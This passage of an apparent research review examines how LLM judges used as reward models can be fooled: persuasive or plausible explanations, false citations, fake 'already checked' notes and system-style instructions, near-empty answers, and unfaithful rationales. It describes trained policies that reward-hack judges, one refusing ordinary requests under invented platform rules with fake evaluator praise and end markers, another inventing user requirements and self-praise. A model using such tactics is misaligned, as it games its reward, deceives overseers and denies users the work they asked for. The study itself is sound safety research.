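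One of these decision models, Kev-4B, shares its base model with Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary language model that can reason. On LLMBar, which tests whether judges can detect answers that don't follow instructions, Qwen3.5-4B scored 67.3% without reasoning and 84.7% with it, while Kev-4B scored 81.1% with a checklist. On JudgeBench, where the judge has to work out which answer is correct, Kev-4B scored only 68.3% with the checklist, compared with 84.0% for Qwen3.5-4B with reasoning, even though a token limit cut off the reasoning in 63% of cases.

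So a checklist can replace much of the reasoning when the hard part is knowing what to look for, but not when it is finding out whether a claim is true. The strongest decision models gained almost nothing from checklists, possibly because they were already looking for the right things.

### Answers that argue for themselves

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, added persuasive sentences to wrong solutions to maths problems, where rhetoric should not affect the grade. They tested 14 judges, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and several sizes of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. All of these models were released in April 2025 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model.

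Every judge gave higher scores to wrong solutions under at least one kind of persuasion, but the increases were usually small. The most effective technique, suggesting that the judge had approved similar reasoning before, raised scores by 3.6% on average where it worked. Qwen2.5-72B's average score for wrong solutions from one benchmark rose from 3.48 to 3.59 out of 5. These solutions contained deliberate errors, so the high score without persuasion is arguably a bigger problem than the increase.

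That average leaves out cases where persuasion failed or backfired. For GPT-4o, scores rose in only 14 of 42 combinations of technique and benchmark. Claiming that most people agreed with the solution lowered its scores on all six benchmarks.

Small score increases can still matter in GRPO when answers would otherwise tie, and ties are common on coarse scales. Subramanian reports that when GPT-5.6 with reasoning scored 16 answers to the same question from 1 to 6, an average of 12 shared the top score, compared with only three on a scale from 1 to 100. Persuasion techniques can also raise scores more when combined. With Qwen2.5-14B as the judge, Hwang and colleagues combined two techniques and raised the average score on one benchmark from 3.02 to 3.34.

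They also asked Qwen2.5-14B to reason before scoring. This tended to increase the effect, because the judge often included the persuasive claims in its justification. An instruction to ignore persuasion helped against some techniques but not others. Both results come from one judge on one benchmark, and prompting an ordinary model to reason is a weak substitute for testing a model trained to reason.

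Flattery may not be necessary to mislead a judge. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 newer judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, with or without an explanation. The judges included GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.1 Pro and open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Each chose one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The main results don't separate judges that reasoned from those that didn't.

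On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers that came alone, but only 29.7% of those with an ordinary explanation. The rate was about the same, 29.9%, when the explanation used one of 41 persuasion techniques, and the more rhetorical techniques worked no better than the plainer ones. Explanations helped wrong answers only when they supported the particular answer. Vague filler made the judges slightly stricter, and explanations borrowed from other questions made them much stricter.

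The judges also rejected fewer right answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. To find out whether they had become worse at telling right from wrong or just more lenient, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory:

discrimination = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

strictness = ½ [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)].

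Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. The average rates give a discrimination of 0.54 without explanations and 0.61 with them, so the judges were no worse at telling the answers apart. Strictness fell from −0.46 to −0.84. Overall accuracy dropped by less than 2 points, so accuracy alone would barely have shown the effect.

A policy trained on such a judge would earn more reward by adding a plausible explanation to any answer, right or wrong. In GRPO, this gain should shrink once every answer in a group has an explanation. The policy would then explain every answer without having become more accurate.

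The effect of explanations varied between models. When wrong answers came with explanations, the open models' rejection rate fell by about 20 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more of them. Having the judge solve the question first, which is a kind of reasoning, gave limited and inconsistent protection.

### Tone, citations and notes to the judge

Changes in emotional tone produce the largest reversals. Subramanian used pairs from CALM, an existing collection of bias tests, and compared verdicts before and after a rewrite. The table shows how often the verdict stayed the same.

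| Change | GPT-5.6, no reasoning | GPT-5.6, reasoning | Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer made angry | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Better answer made fearful | 18% | 22% | 29% |
| Better answer made sad | 21% | 31% | 42% |
| Worse answer made cheerful | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Worse answer made longer | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Worse answer given a false book citation | 67% | 71% | 69% |

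Two of the models compared each rewrite with its original. For each kind of change in the table, they agreed that at least 83% of the rewrites had kept the substance. Limiting the analysis to those rewrites hardly changed the results, and reasoning helped only a little.

It is less clear that tone should be irrelevant. The judges were told to put correctness first, then instruction-following, then helpfulness, and many people would find an angry answer less helpful. The reversals are too frequent for tone to be only a tie-breaker, but they may partly reflect what users want. They also give a policy little to exploit, because it can't make competing answers angry, and making a bad answer cheerful hardly helped.

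The false citations are more worrying because a policy can invent them itself. They changed about 30% of verdicts, even when the judge was Opus 5.5 with reasoning. That figure counts changes in either direction, so it overstates how often a false citation changed the verdict in favor of the answer that included it.

Cruder tricks barely worked on the strong judges. Subramanian appended a note to the wrong answer, falsely assuring the evaluator that someone had checked it. All the judges had instructions to ignore such claims. The note reversed 2.3% of GPT-5.6's correct verdicts without reasoning and 1.1% with it. Claude Haiku 5.5, which didn't reason, improved from 74.6% to 88.1% accuracy with the note, apparently because it counted the note against the answer. The small Qwen3.5-4B, also without reasoning, reversed 77.3% of its correct verdicts. General capability seems to have mattered more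 here than reasoning.

A checklist often protected the decision models against the note. It cut the share of reversed verdicts from 23.3% to 4.9% for Jev 1.14 and from 49.0% to 19.8% for Mercury-Decide. But it made some models more vulnerable to a different trick, a fake instruction formatted as if it came from the system running the judge. For DReX-Max, one of the two most accurate decision models, the checklist raised the share of verdicts reversed by this trick from 5.1% to 21.7%.

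The checklist format also presents each answer to the judge separately instead of side by side, and either change could explain the results. None of these models writes out its reasoning, so a reasoning judge with a rubric might behave differently.

Checking answers against a reference was a more dependable guard against length bias. Jev's accuracy was 12.9 points lower when the worse answer was the more elaborate one than when the better answer was. The gap shrank to 0.1 points when Jev only had to say whether the final answer matched a reference. This method works only for questions with a definite final answer.

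### Answers with no content

A judge can be fooled even when it has the reference answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B, an ordinary 2024 model that didn't reason before its verdict. The judge had the right answer to each question and only needed to check whether the policy's answer matched. But the policy stopped answering, and on new questions 94% of its outputs contained only the same short heading, the kind that normally introduces a solution. The judge marked about 90% of such empty outputs as correct.

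The researchers then tried ten empty answers on other judges, including single punctuation marks, a blank space and generic opening phrases. Averaged over five sets of questions, Llama 3 70B accepted 81% of them, Qwen2.5-72B 67%, GPT-4o 15% and Claude Sonnet 4 12%. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, had the lowest rate among the general-purpose models, at 6%, but it accepted one of the opening phrases on 37% of grade-school maths problems.

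Asking ordinary models to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts had mixed results. The acceptance rate fell from 67% to 51% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 13% to 40% for Qwen2.5-7B. The Llama judges mostly improved.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that larger judges solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution instead of the answer they should be grading. They had noticed Claude Sonnet 4 occasionally doing this. When they removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate fell from 88% to zero on grade-school maths, but only from 62% to 50% on open-ended questions. If the explanation is right, reasoning could make the problem worse by giving the judge more room to solve the question.

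Their main remedy was to train the judge. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the mixture accepted 0.1% of the empty answers, none of which had appeared in its training. It also agreed with human graders more than it had before training. An earlier judge trained on the 160,000 ordinary examples alone accepted only 1.1% of the empty answers, so most of the protection came from ordinary grading training.

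*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on judges, traces a weakness of this kind to the same habit of solving the question independently, and also describes dedicated training as the remedy. Such training may not cover every misleading phrase. Zhao and colleagues point out that their fragments all come from the beginnings of solutions, and that phrases from the end, such as those announcing a final check, could mislead a judge too.

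### Chosen manipulations and searched ones

Researchers chose almost all of these manipulations in advance, apart from the heading that started Zhao and colleagues' study. A policy in training searches for its own manipulations and needs only one that works, so a judge's average over a list of cues can understate its vulnerability. For o1, the average was 6%, but the worst case was 37%.

Whether a policy gains reward by exploiting a judge's weakness also depends on how much reward it could get otherwise, which tests on fixed answers don't measure. A policy that solves 80% of grade-school maths problems would lose reward by switching to an opening phrase that o1 accepts 37% of the time. But on a problem that the policy never solves, the same phrase would sometimes be the only answer in the group to get any reward, and training would reinforce it.

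Automated searches come somewhat closer to what a policy does. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for ones similar to the opening phrases that had worked. GPT-4o accepted one of these new phrases on 50% of grade-school maths problems, close to the 54% for the best original. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* describes JudgeDeceiver, an attack that uses optimization to construct the text it injects. Such an attacker can try strings that a policy would rarely write, but a policy can change its whole way of answering gradually, through many updates.

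Good performance on ordinary answers does little to rule out this failure. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.88 for agreement with human graders, close to GPT-4o's 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Yet Qwen2.5-72B also rewarded a policy for writing a heading and stopping.

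## Whether a judge's stated reasons are its real reasons

Most of those tests recorded the judge's verdict but not its explanation, or rationale. A rationale is faithful if it names what moved the verdict. Suppose a judge gives higher scores to answers about chest pain that cite a medical journal, but its rationales praise only their advice about emergency care. The policy learns from the scores, so it learns to add citations, which are not among the stated criteria. A developer who read the rationales would think the emergency advice was earning the reward and would miss the exploit.

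### Labels that move verdicts without appearing in the reasons

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested whether judges state their real reasons by attaching invented labels to pairs of answers. The labels attributed an answer to an expert, an ordinary person or a language model, or dated it to 1950 or 2025. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the answer they judged better and gave a reason. The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again about the same answers. They used 100 pairs of explanations from ELI5, a collection of simple answers to questions on Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench.

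They define the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip when the labels are swapped, but the figures they report are a net difference:

verdict shift = (how often the judge picks the first answer when it has label A and the other has label B) − (how often it picks the first answer when the labels are reversed).

GPT-4o picked the first ELI5 answer 72% of the time when that answer was labelled new and the other old, and 42% of the time with the labels reversed. At least 30 of the 100 verdicts therefore changed, and the number could be higher because flips in opposite directions cancel out.

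Gemini shifted 16 points towards newer explanations. For stories, GPT-4o shifted 16 points and Gemini shifted 4. GPT-4o also favoured explanations by an "expert" over those from an unknown source by 18 points, and Gemini favoured stories by a "human" over those by a language model by 22. Several other shifts were only 3 to 7 points, which could be chance with 100 pairs.

The second measure, the cue acknowledgment rate, is the share of rationales that mention the label. It was zero in every condition. The judges' rationales listed qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness as the reasons for their choices.

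A larger study, *The Judge Who Never Admits* by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), used six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows the results for the date labels with five of the judges.

| Judge | Explanations: shift to "new" | Explanations: label mentioned | Stories: shift to "new" | Stories: label mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
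| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 points | 0% | 9 points | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on stories and never mentioned the date.

Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the date when they judged explanations, but it swayed them about as much as it swayed the judges that didn't mention it. A developer who read their rationales would at least have known about the bias. The acknowledgment rate covers all verdicts, including those that the label didn't change, so Qwen's 57% doesn't show how often it acknowledged the label when its verdict did change. A rate of zero is easier to interpret, because it means that no rationale for a changed verdict acknowledged the label.

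Judges can also mention a label that has little effect. Qwen mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its rationales for explanations, but its net shift was only 3 points. Counting mentions therefore doesn't measure faithfulness very precisely in either direction.

Some of the labels may also be relevant. A scientific explanation from 1950 could be out of date, so a careful reader might trust it less. That defence works less well for stories. Across all the labels, the average size of the shift was 23 points for stories and 18 for explanations, but only 2% of the rationales for stories mentioned the label, compared with 10% for explanations.

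### The verdict came first

In both studies, the judge had to give its choice before its reason. Language models write text in order, so the reason could not have influenced the choice, and the judge may have been unable to identify what did. These results are good evidence against trusting explanations written after a verdict, but they are much weaker evidence about judges that reason first.

The models are also old by late-2026 standards, and most of them don't reason before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash can do so, but the researchers counted mentions only in its final justification.

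Asking a judge for its reasons before its verdict doesn't necessarily make it a better judge. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had judges check answers against rubric items and write a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. Another model then checked whether each critique supported its verdict, and in seven of eight settings, critiques passed more often when the verdict came first. But a judge that has already given its verdict only has to write something that agrees with it, so this consistency is weak evidence that the critique gives the judge's real reasons.

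They also trained small policies on the judges' scores. Putting the verdict before the critique gave the best average result, or tied for it, in 12 of 16 comparisons. These included all eight with the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, but only four of eight with gpt-oss-20b. Since gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, the order of its visible output may matter less. The researchers suggest that a weak judge's mistaken critique can anchor the verdict that follows. If so, reasons written first affect the verdict but sometimes make it worse.

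### Naming criteria and collecting evidence

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, use a causal definition to study what they call rationalization bias, the habit of giving plausible reasons that didn't produce the verdict. They hold the texts fixed, change an irrelevant cue, and check two conditions:

P(verdict | texts, cue) = P(verdict | texts)

E[φ(explanation) | texts, cue] = E[φ(explanation) | texts].

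Here φ is any measurable property of the explanation, such as how closely its wording matches the label. A judge that meets both conditions is cue-invariant.

The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of the experiments, each judge compared two paraphrased summaries by the same model, so they differed little in quality. The judges received no labels, true labels saying whether a language model or an older program wrote each summary, swapped labels, or meaningless badges. In a fifth condition, they judged with swapped labels and then learned the true ones.

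The researchers compared three ways of judging. In the first, they asked the judge for a direct verdict with a short explanation. In the second, they told it to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third, they had it write notes with quotations for each criterion, locked those notes, and based the scores and verdict on them alone.

They also padded one summary with redundant text or rewrote it in a more confident tone. The ranges below cover the five judges.

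| Measure | Direct verdict | Named criteria | Locked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts moved towards padded summary | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Explanations matching the padding cue | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |
| Verdicts moved towards confident summary | 4–11 points | 8–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Explanations matching the confidence cue | 48–67% | 50–70% | 18–26% |

Naming criteria made the judges easier to sway. The researchers think that a criterion such as fluency lets a judge reward an assertive tone. The judge might then use the stated criteria to justify a bias it already had. However, the printed prompt for this condition still puts the verdict before the explanation, although the researchers describe the judge as making notes and scores first. The result may therefore reflect the effect of naming criteria more than the effect of reasoning through them.

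Locked evidence also made verdicts more stable. After the judge learned the true labels, 5% to 22% of verdicts based on locked evidence changed, compared with 76% to 85% of direct verdicts. Part of this stability comes from ties. Without labels, judges using locked evidence called 82% to 94% of the pairs equal, while direct judges almost never did. Calling two paraphrases equal is reasonable, but a reward that produces many ties gives a policy little to learn from.

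The results come from single runs without confidence intervals, and one is puzzling. All of the measured movement in the direct verdicts was towards the favoured label when the labels were true, but almost none was when they were swapped. A simple preference for one label should have appeared in both cases.

Cue invariance also differs from faithfulness, since a judge that openly says it trusted the expert label is faithful but fails the test. Passing doesn't establish faithfulness either, because a judge that ignores every label in the test could still misreport its reasons on other questions. Tapwal and colleagues treat cue invariance as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations.

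### What happens when judges reason first

A direct test of a judge that reasons before giving its verdict could change the reasoning and check whether the verdict changes accordingly. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, requires faithful reasoning to be consistent with the answer and to causally influence it.

Even reasoning that influences a verdict can leave out something important. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for such omissions in seven models making hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. They flagged a factor if it significantly changed the decisions but the models' chains of thought didn't cite it as a justification. The factors they found included Spanish fluency and the formality of the writing. The models were judging applicants instead of answers, but the task is similar enough to suggest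 that style could affect a reasoning judge's verdict without appearing in its stated reasons.

Reasoning models may state their real reasons somewhat more often than other models. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) found that they mentioned easy and moderately difficult cues slightly more often than non-reasoning models did. Neither type mentioned difficult cues often.

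Another worry is that the model decides early and spends the rest of its reasoning justifying that decision. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes earlier research as showing this pattern, and re-examines it by asking a model for its verdict after each part of its reasoning. The final verdict alone can't settle whether this happens because, as *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) points out, a judge that writes its reasons first has already committed to a position in its prose before it writes the verdict.

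Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EDIT*, followed this process in a model marking exam answers. They stopped the grader, Qwen3-8B, after each step of its reasoning and measured how likely it was to give each possible mark. From these probabilities they calculated

expected mark after step k = Σ m × pₖ(m),

where pₖ(m) is the probability of mark m after that step. A step is harmful if it moves the expected mark further from the one the examiner gave.

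In one example, the grader correctly credits two points on a four-mark question. It then rejects two other correct phrases because their wording differs from the mark scheme, its expected mark moves away from the correct mark, and it awards 2 out of 4. In the wrong gradings they examined, the researchers mostly chose to repair steps in the middle or near the end of the reasoning, so the grader's mark was not always settled at the start.

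They then rewrote the harmful steps and let the grader continue. This led to the correct mark more often than rewriting randomly chosen steps at similar positions, which is evidence that the written reasoning affects the result. But no correction succeeded for 63% of the wrong gradings in biology and 76% in history. The model that rewrote the steps had a checklist written with knowledge of the correct mark. The researchers tried to stop it from copying the checklist, but some of that information may still have helped.

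Wu and colleagues trained the grader on the successful repairs, then used reinforcement learning with a penalty when its expected mark was too far from the correct one. On exam questions it hadn't seen in training, its agreement with the correct marks rose from 0.76 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

They also tested whether the grader followed the stated criteria by changing the mark scheme in ways that had a known effect on the correct mark:

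rule sensitivity = change in the grader's mark ÷ change required by the new rules.

A value of 1 is ideal. Shifting the bands that mark schemes use to separate levels of answer produced an average error of only 0.09 in the untrained grader. Rescaling the number of points available produced an error of 0.73, where ignoring the change completely would produce an error of 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the marks reduced this error only to 0.71, even though it made the grader more accurate on biology questions. Training on the repaired reasoning reduced it to 0.50. A grader can therefore agree well with examiners while adjusting too little to changes in the mark scheme.

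A simpler check is to measure how well a judge's scores on individual criteria explain its overall verdict. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that they explain 74% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's verdicts but only 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, a reasoning model. The unexplained variation could include random noise as well as hidden criteria. Either way, a developer would learn very little about DeepSeek's verdicts from its criterion scores alone.

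### Bad reasons can be honest ones

Training a judge only on whether its verdicts are correct does nothing to make its reasons faithful. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge's average reward is then the probability that its verdict is correct. Two equally accurate judges therefore get the same average reward, even if one checks facts and the other invents reasons.

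Sun and colleagues score a rationale on whether its claims are sound, whether it covers the important issues, and whether the verdict follows from it. Training judges on both these scores and correct verdicts raised the share of pairs they judged correctly in both orders by up to 14.8 points over the untrained judges. Even a sound rationale, however, may not be the reason a judge reached its verdict.

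*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges reached correct verdicts for reasons that missed the main point of a reference explanation. On one benchmark, when the judges reasoned first, this rate fell from 20.5% to 11.7% for GPT-5 and from 44.8% to 34.9% for a small Qwen3 model, but rose from 24.9% to 29.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Gemini 3 Pro's low rate of 5.6% isn't a fair comparison, because that model both prepared the reference explanations and checked the rationales against them.

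In one example from Lai and colleagues, someone is upset about a bad presentation, and the judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply but gives the reply's bullet points as the reason. Lai and colleagues count this as a failure. But if the bullet points did decide the verdict, the rationale is faithful, and a developer can learn from it what a policy could exploit.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) describes a similar case. A user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters, and o3-mini preferred a response partly because of its heading, "Under 100 Characters". The larger o3 checked the lengths. Both models picked the same response as the human experts, so their accuracy on this question was identical. A policy trained on o3-mini's scores might learn to label its responses as following an instruction when they don't, but in this case a developer could have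 spotted the danger by reading o3-mini's rationale.

A judge that gives poor reasons may also train a worse policy. Lai and colleagues compared two judges that agreed with human preferences about equally often, 74.7% and 74.1% of the time. The first gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts and the second for 40%. The policy trained with the first judge got worse while its reward kept rising, and the policy trained with the second improved. Across a handful of judges, how often a judge was right for sound reasons correlated with policy quality at 0.95, compared with 0.37 for accuracy alone. The judges were too few and too closely related to show that bad reasons caused the difference, but accuracy alone was clearly a poor predictor of policy quality.

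### When hidden criteria make gaming harder or easier

Whether a rationale is faithful makes no direct difference to a policy that receives only scores. But an unfaithful rationale can mislead a policy that uses the judge's written critiques or rubric to infer what the judge rewards. If the critiques praise precision but citations actually raise the score, the policy might add precise-sounding details instead of citations, at least until its scores corrected the mistake. A policy that was honestly trying to improve would be misled in the same way, so hiding the criteria is a poor defence.

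Unfaithful rationales make gaming harder for developers to detect. Developers may see rising scores and sensible explanations while the policy exploits something that neither reveals. They can fix the judge or the rubric if the rationale shows that the judge rewarded a heading in which the response praises itself, but they have no obvious reason to look for a problem if the rationale cites concision instead.

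Giving the rationales to another model doesn't reliably solve this. In *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-72B answered multiple-choice questions that came with a misleading cue, such as a claim that most people had chosen a particular option. A second model then read the question, the cue and Qwen's reasoning, and gave a final answer. With the majority cue, Kimi K2.5 was right 87.5% of the time on its own, but only 40% after reading Qwen's reasoning. With a false claim of expert support, reading the reasoning lowered its accuracy from 82% to 50%.

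Other combinations worked better. When the cue was the user's own opinion, GLM-5 raised accuracy from Qwen's 65.5% to 89%, but it scored 88.5% without reading Qwen's reasoning, so the reasoning added almost nothing. None of the second models was told to look for bias, and such an instruction might have helped.

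## Training policies against reasoning and non-reasoning judges

Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, tested whether reasoning makes a judge harder to exploit. They trained policies on scores from reasoning and non-reasoning judges, then checked the policies with a stronger model.

### How the experiment worked

The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, set to its highest reasoning effort. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 judges to give the same scores. The non-reasoning judges had 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters. The reasoning judges had at most 8 billion because they take more compute to train and run.

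The reasoning judges also learned to copy the reference judge's written reasoning, called its traces. Reinforcement learning then gave them the reward

reward = 1 − (judge's score − reference score)² ÷ 81,

where 81 is the largest possible squared error. This second stage mainly fixed formatting. Before it, 5% to 10% of the judges' outputs were malformed, for example because they never stopped. Most of what the reasoning judges learned about judging therefore came from the traces.

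The policies were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, all of them small models that answer without reasoning first. They trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, on prompts that the researchers had not used to train the judges. The reward was the judge's expected score,

expected score = Σ s × p(s),

where p(s) is the probability the judge gave to score s. This separates answers that would tie if the judge gave only whole numbers. At intervals, gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

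As in the 2022 experiments on overoptimization, a single model both labelled the judges' training data and gave the final measure of quality.

### Similar agreement, opposite results

Training brought both kinds of judge into close agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of 738 answers. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8, the 8-billion reasoning judge 89.3 and the 4-billion reasoning judge 85.9. There is no reason in these scores to expect the 4-billion reasoning judge to train better policies than the 14-billion non-reasoning one.

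Every policy trained on a non-reasoning judge ended up severely hacking its reward. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. With the largest judge, the researchers also penalized the policy for drifting from its starting point, but it still hacked the reward at all four penalty strengths they tried.

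Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar effect of size on grade-school maths, where correctness is easy to check. The judges said whether a solution was right without reasoning and without seeing the correct answer. Wang measured how badly training had fooled each judge as

share fooled = (F − F₀) ÷ (1 − F₀),

where F₀ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepted at the start and F is the share it accepted late in training. With a policy of 0.5 billion parameters, this came to 0.98 for a Qwen2.5 judge with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.82 for one with 3 billion and 0.37 for one with 7 billion. Even the largest judge mostly just resisted being fooled. No combination of policy and judge raised average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points.

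Policies trained with Liu and colleagues' 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges again got almost the highest possible scores from those judges. But this time their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply.

The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, did not produce this result. Policies trained on it got worse as training went on, although less so than those trained on a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

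### What the Llama policy had learned

The Llama policy trained on the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had learned to refuse ordinary requests. It claimed that a platform rule forbade the task, added a marker suggesting that the response had ended, and then wrote what looked like an evaluator's notes praising the refusal and describing the supposed rule in detail. It tailored the rule to the request, so a user who asked for an essay got a rule against writing essays. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs and found that the policy used this strategy consistently.

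In the published example, gpt-oss-120b treated the invented rule as real and gave the refusal a 9. It reasoned that the user had asked for something forbidden, that refusing was therefore correct, and that the answer contained nothing adversarial.

To guard against this kind of attack, the judge's instructions included a rule against answers written to win high scores and markers showing where the answer began and ended. The researchers also rewrote the prompt to target this trick and put rules in the system prompt, which models are supposed to give more weight. The judge still missed it. It checked for adversarial content, as its criteria required, but wrongly concluded that there was none.

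The judge's rationale at least seems faithful. It gave the invented rule as the reason for the high score, so a developer who read it alongside the user's request could have spotted the exploit. From the scores alone, the developer would have seen only a policy that appeared to be improving quickly.

Trial and error would produce the late jump, since a policy rarely happens to write a refusal, a matching rule and a favourable review in one answer. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a policy that exploited a specially built judge on the scale of 300 rewarded responses.

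*When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) reports an accidental case with a similar jump. A Qwen3-4B policy was learning to answer questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. Around step 400, its judged accuracy on a separate set of factual questions rose from about 5% to 95%, but only 6.7% of the responses marked correct contained the reference answer. The policy had learned a style of headings and bullet points that the judge rewarded. Three other models trained in the same project showed nothing unusual.

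A developer who stopped either run a few hundred steps earlier would have seen little sign of a problem. A trial run with a different policy might not have revealed it.

### Success on a public benchmark

Liu and colleagues also tested the Llama policy on Arena-Hard-V2, a widely used benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. It has 250 creative writing prompts and 500 hard prompts, which include programming and maths. The judge, prompts and format differed from those in training.

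They tested a second Llama policy as well, trained on a pairwise judge, which chooses the better of two answers instead of scoring one at a time. Its reward for an answer was

reward = number of other answers in the group that it beats ÷ number of other answers.

Comparing every pair made training about six times slower, so the experiment used only an 8-billion-parameter judge and the Llama policy. The reasoning version of the judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 94.8% of pairs, and the non-reasoning version on 90.0%. As before, the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge hacked it, while gpt-oss-120b rated the policy trained with the reasoning judge highly.

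These are the benchmark scores of the two policies trained on reasoning judges, with some well-known models from 2025 for comparison:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama policy, pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama policy, single-answer judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

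The benchmark adjusts these scores for style. Without that adjustment, and with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the 8-billion-parameter pairwise policy scored 99.2% on creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts, which include programming tasks. The scores for o3 were 89.3% and 80.8%.

### Answers that bring their own requirements

The pairwise policy had found a different trick. In the published example, the user asks for a short program, and the policy writes one. It then restates the request with several added requirements, including exact headings and a particular last word, and gives an answer that meets all of them. It surrounds this with repeated claims that the answer is perfect and dozens of markers suggesting that the text has ended.

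GPT-4.1 treated the additions as the user's own requirements and marked down the competing program, written by o3-mini, for breaking formatting rules the user never set. GPT-4.1 had followed the benchmark's instructions to write its own answer before judging, but that answer already followed the invented rules.

A policy can therefore write to criteria it supplies itself, without access to the judge's. The training judge's instructions gave priority to whether an answer does precisely what the user asked. The policy could satisfy that criterion with almost any answer by inventing requirements that the judge treated as the user's. These requirements were also specific and easy to check, as guides to writing rubrics recommend, so they gave the judge a simple way to choose between the two answers.

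The single-answer policy used a similar method, supplying a rule under which refusing was right, and the judge applied that rule correctly. Both failures are judge errors, because the answers didn't meet the real criteria. A longer list of general criteria wouldn't necessarily have helped, since the judge was wrong about what the user wanted.

*ScalePRM* (2025) describes a cruder version in maths. The policy added another problem to its answer, and the judge graded the solution to that problem instead of the solution to the original one. The policy got perfect scores in training while its test accuracy fell almost to zero.

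If policies game stated criteria, their exploits should resemble those criteria. The evidence for this is mixed. Invented requirements work because the judge rewards following instructions. But no criterion rewarded self-praise or end markers, and one rule was meant to penalize such tactics. The researchers didn't train policies under different criteria, so their results can't show whether the exploits would have changed to match.

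The policies learned all of this from scores alone, but some headings in the pairwise policy's published output closely resemble those that introduce the user's instruction in the judge's prompt. The policy may have found these headings by trial and error, or it may have learned the usual format of such prompts before this training began.

### Rubrics, traces and reasoning effort

Liu and colleagues changed the judges in several ways to find out why the results differed. The table shows each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on fixed answers, and the last column shows gpt-oss-120b's evaluation of the trained policies.

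| Training judge | Agreement | Result for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Severe hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Similar hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, high-effort traces | 85.9 | Scores keep rising |
| 8B, reasoning, high-effort traces | 89.3 | Scores keep rising |
| 4B, reasoning, no traces | 85.1 | Hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, no traces | 86.0 | Hacking |
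| 8B, reasoning, medium-effort traces | 86.0 | Better than low effort, worse than high |
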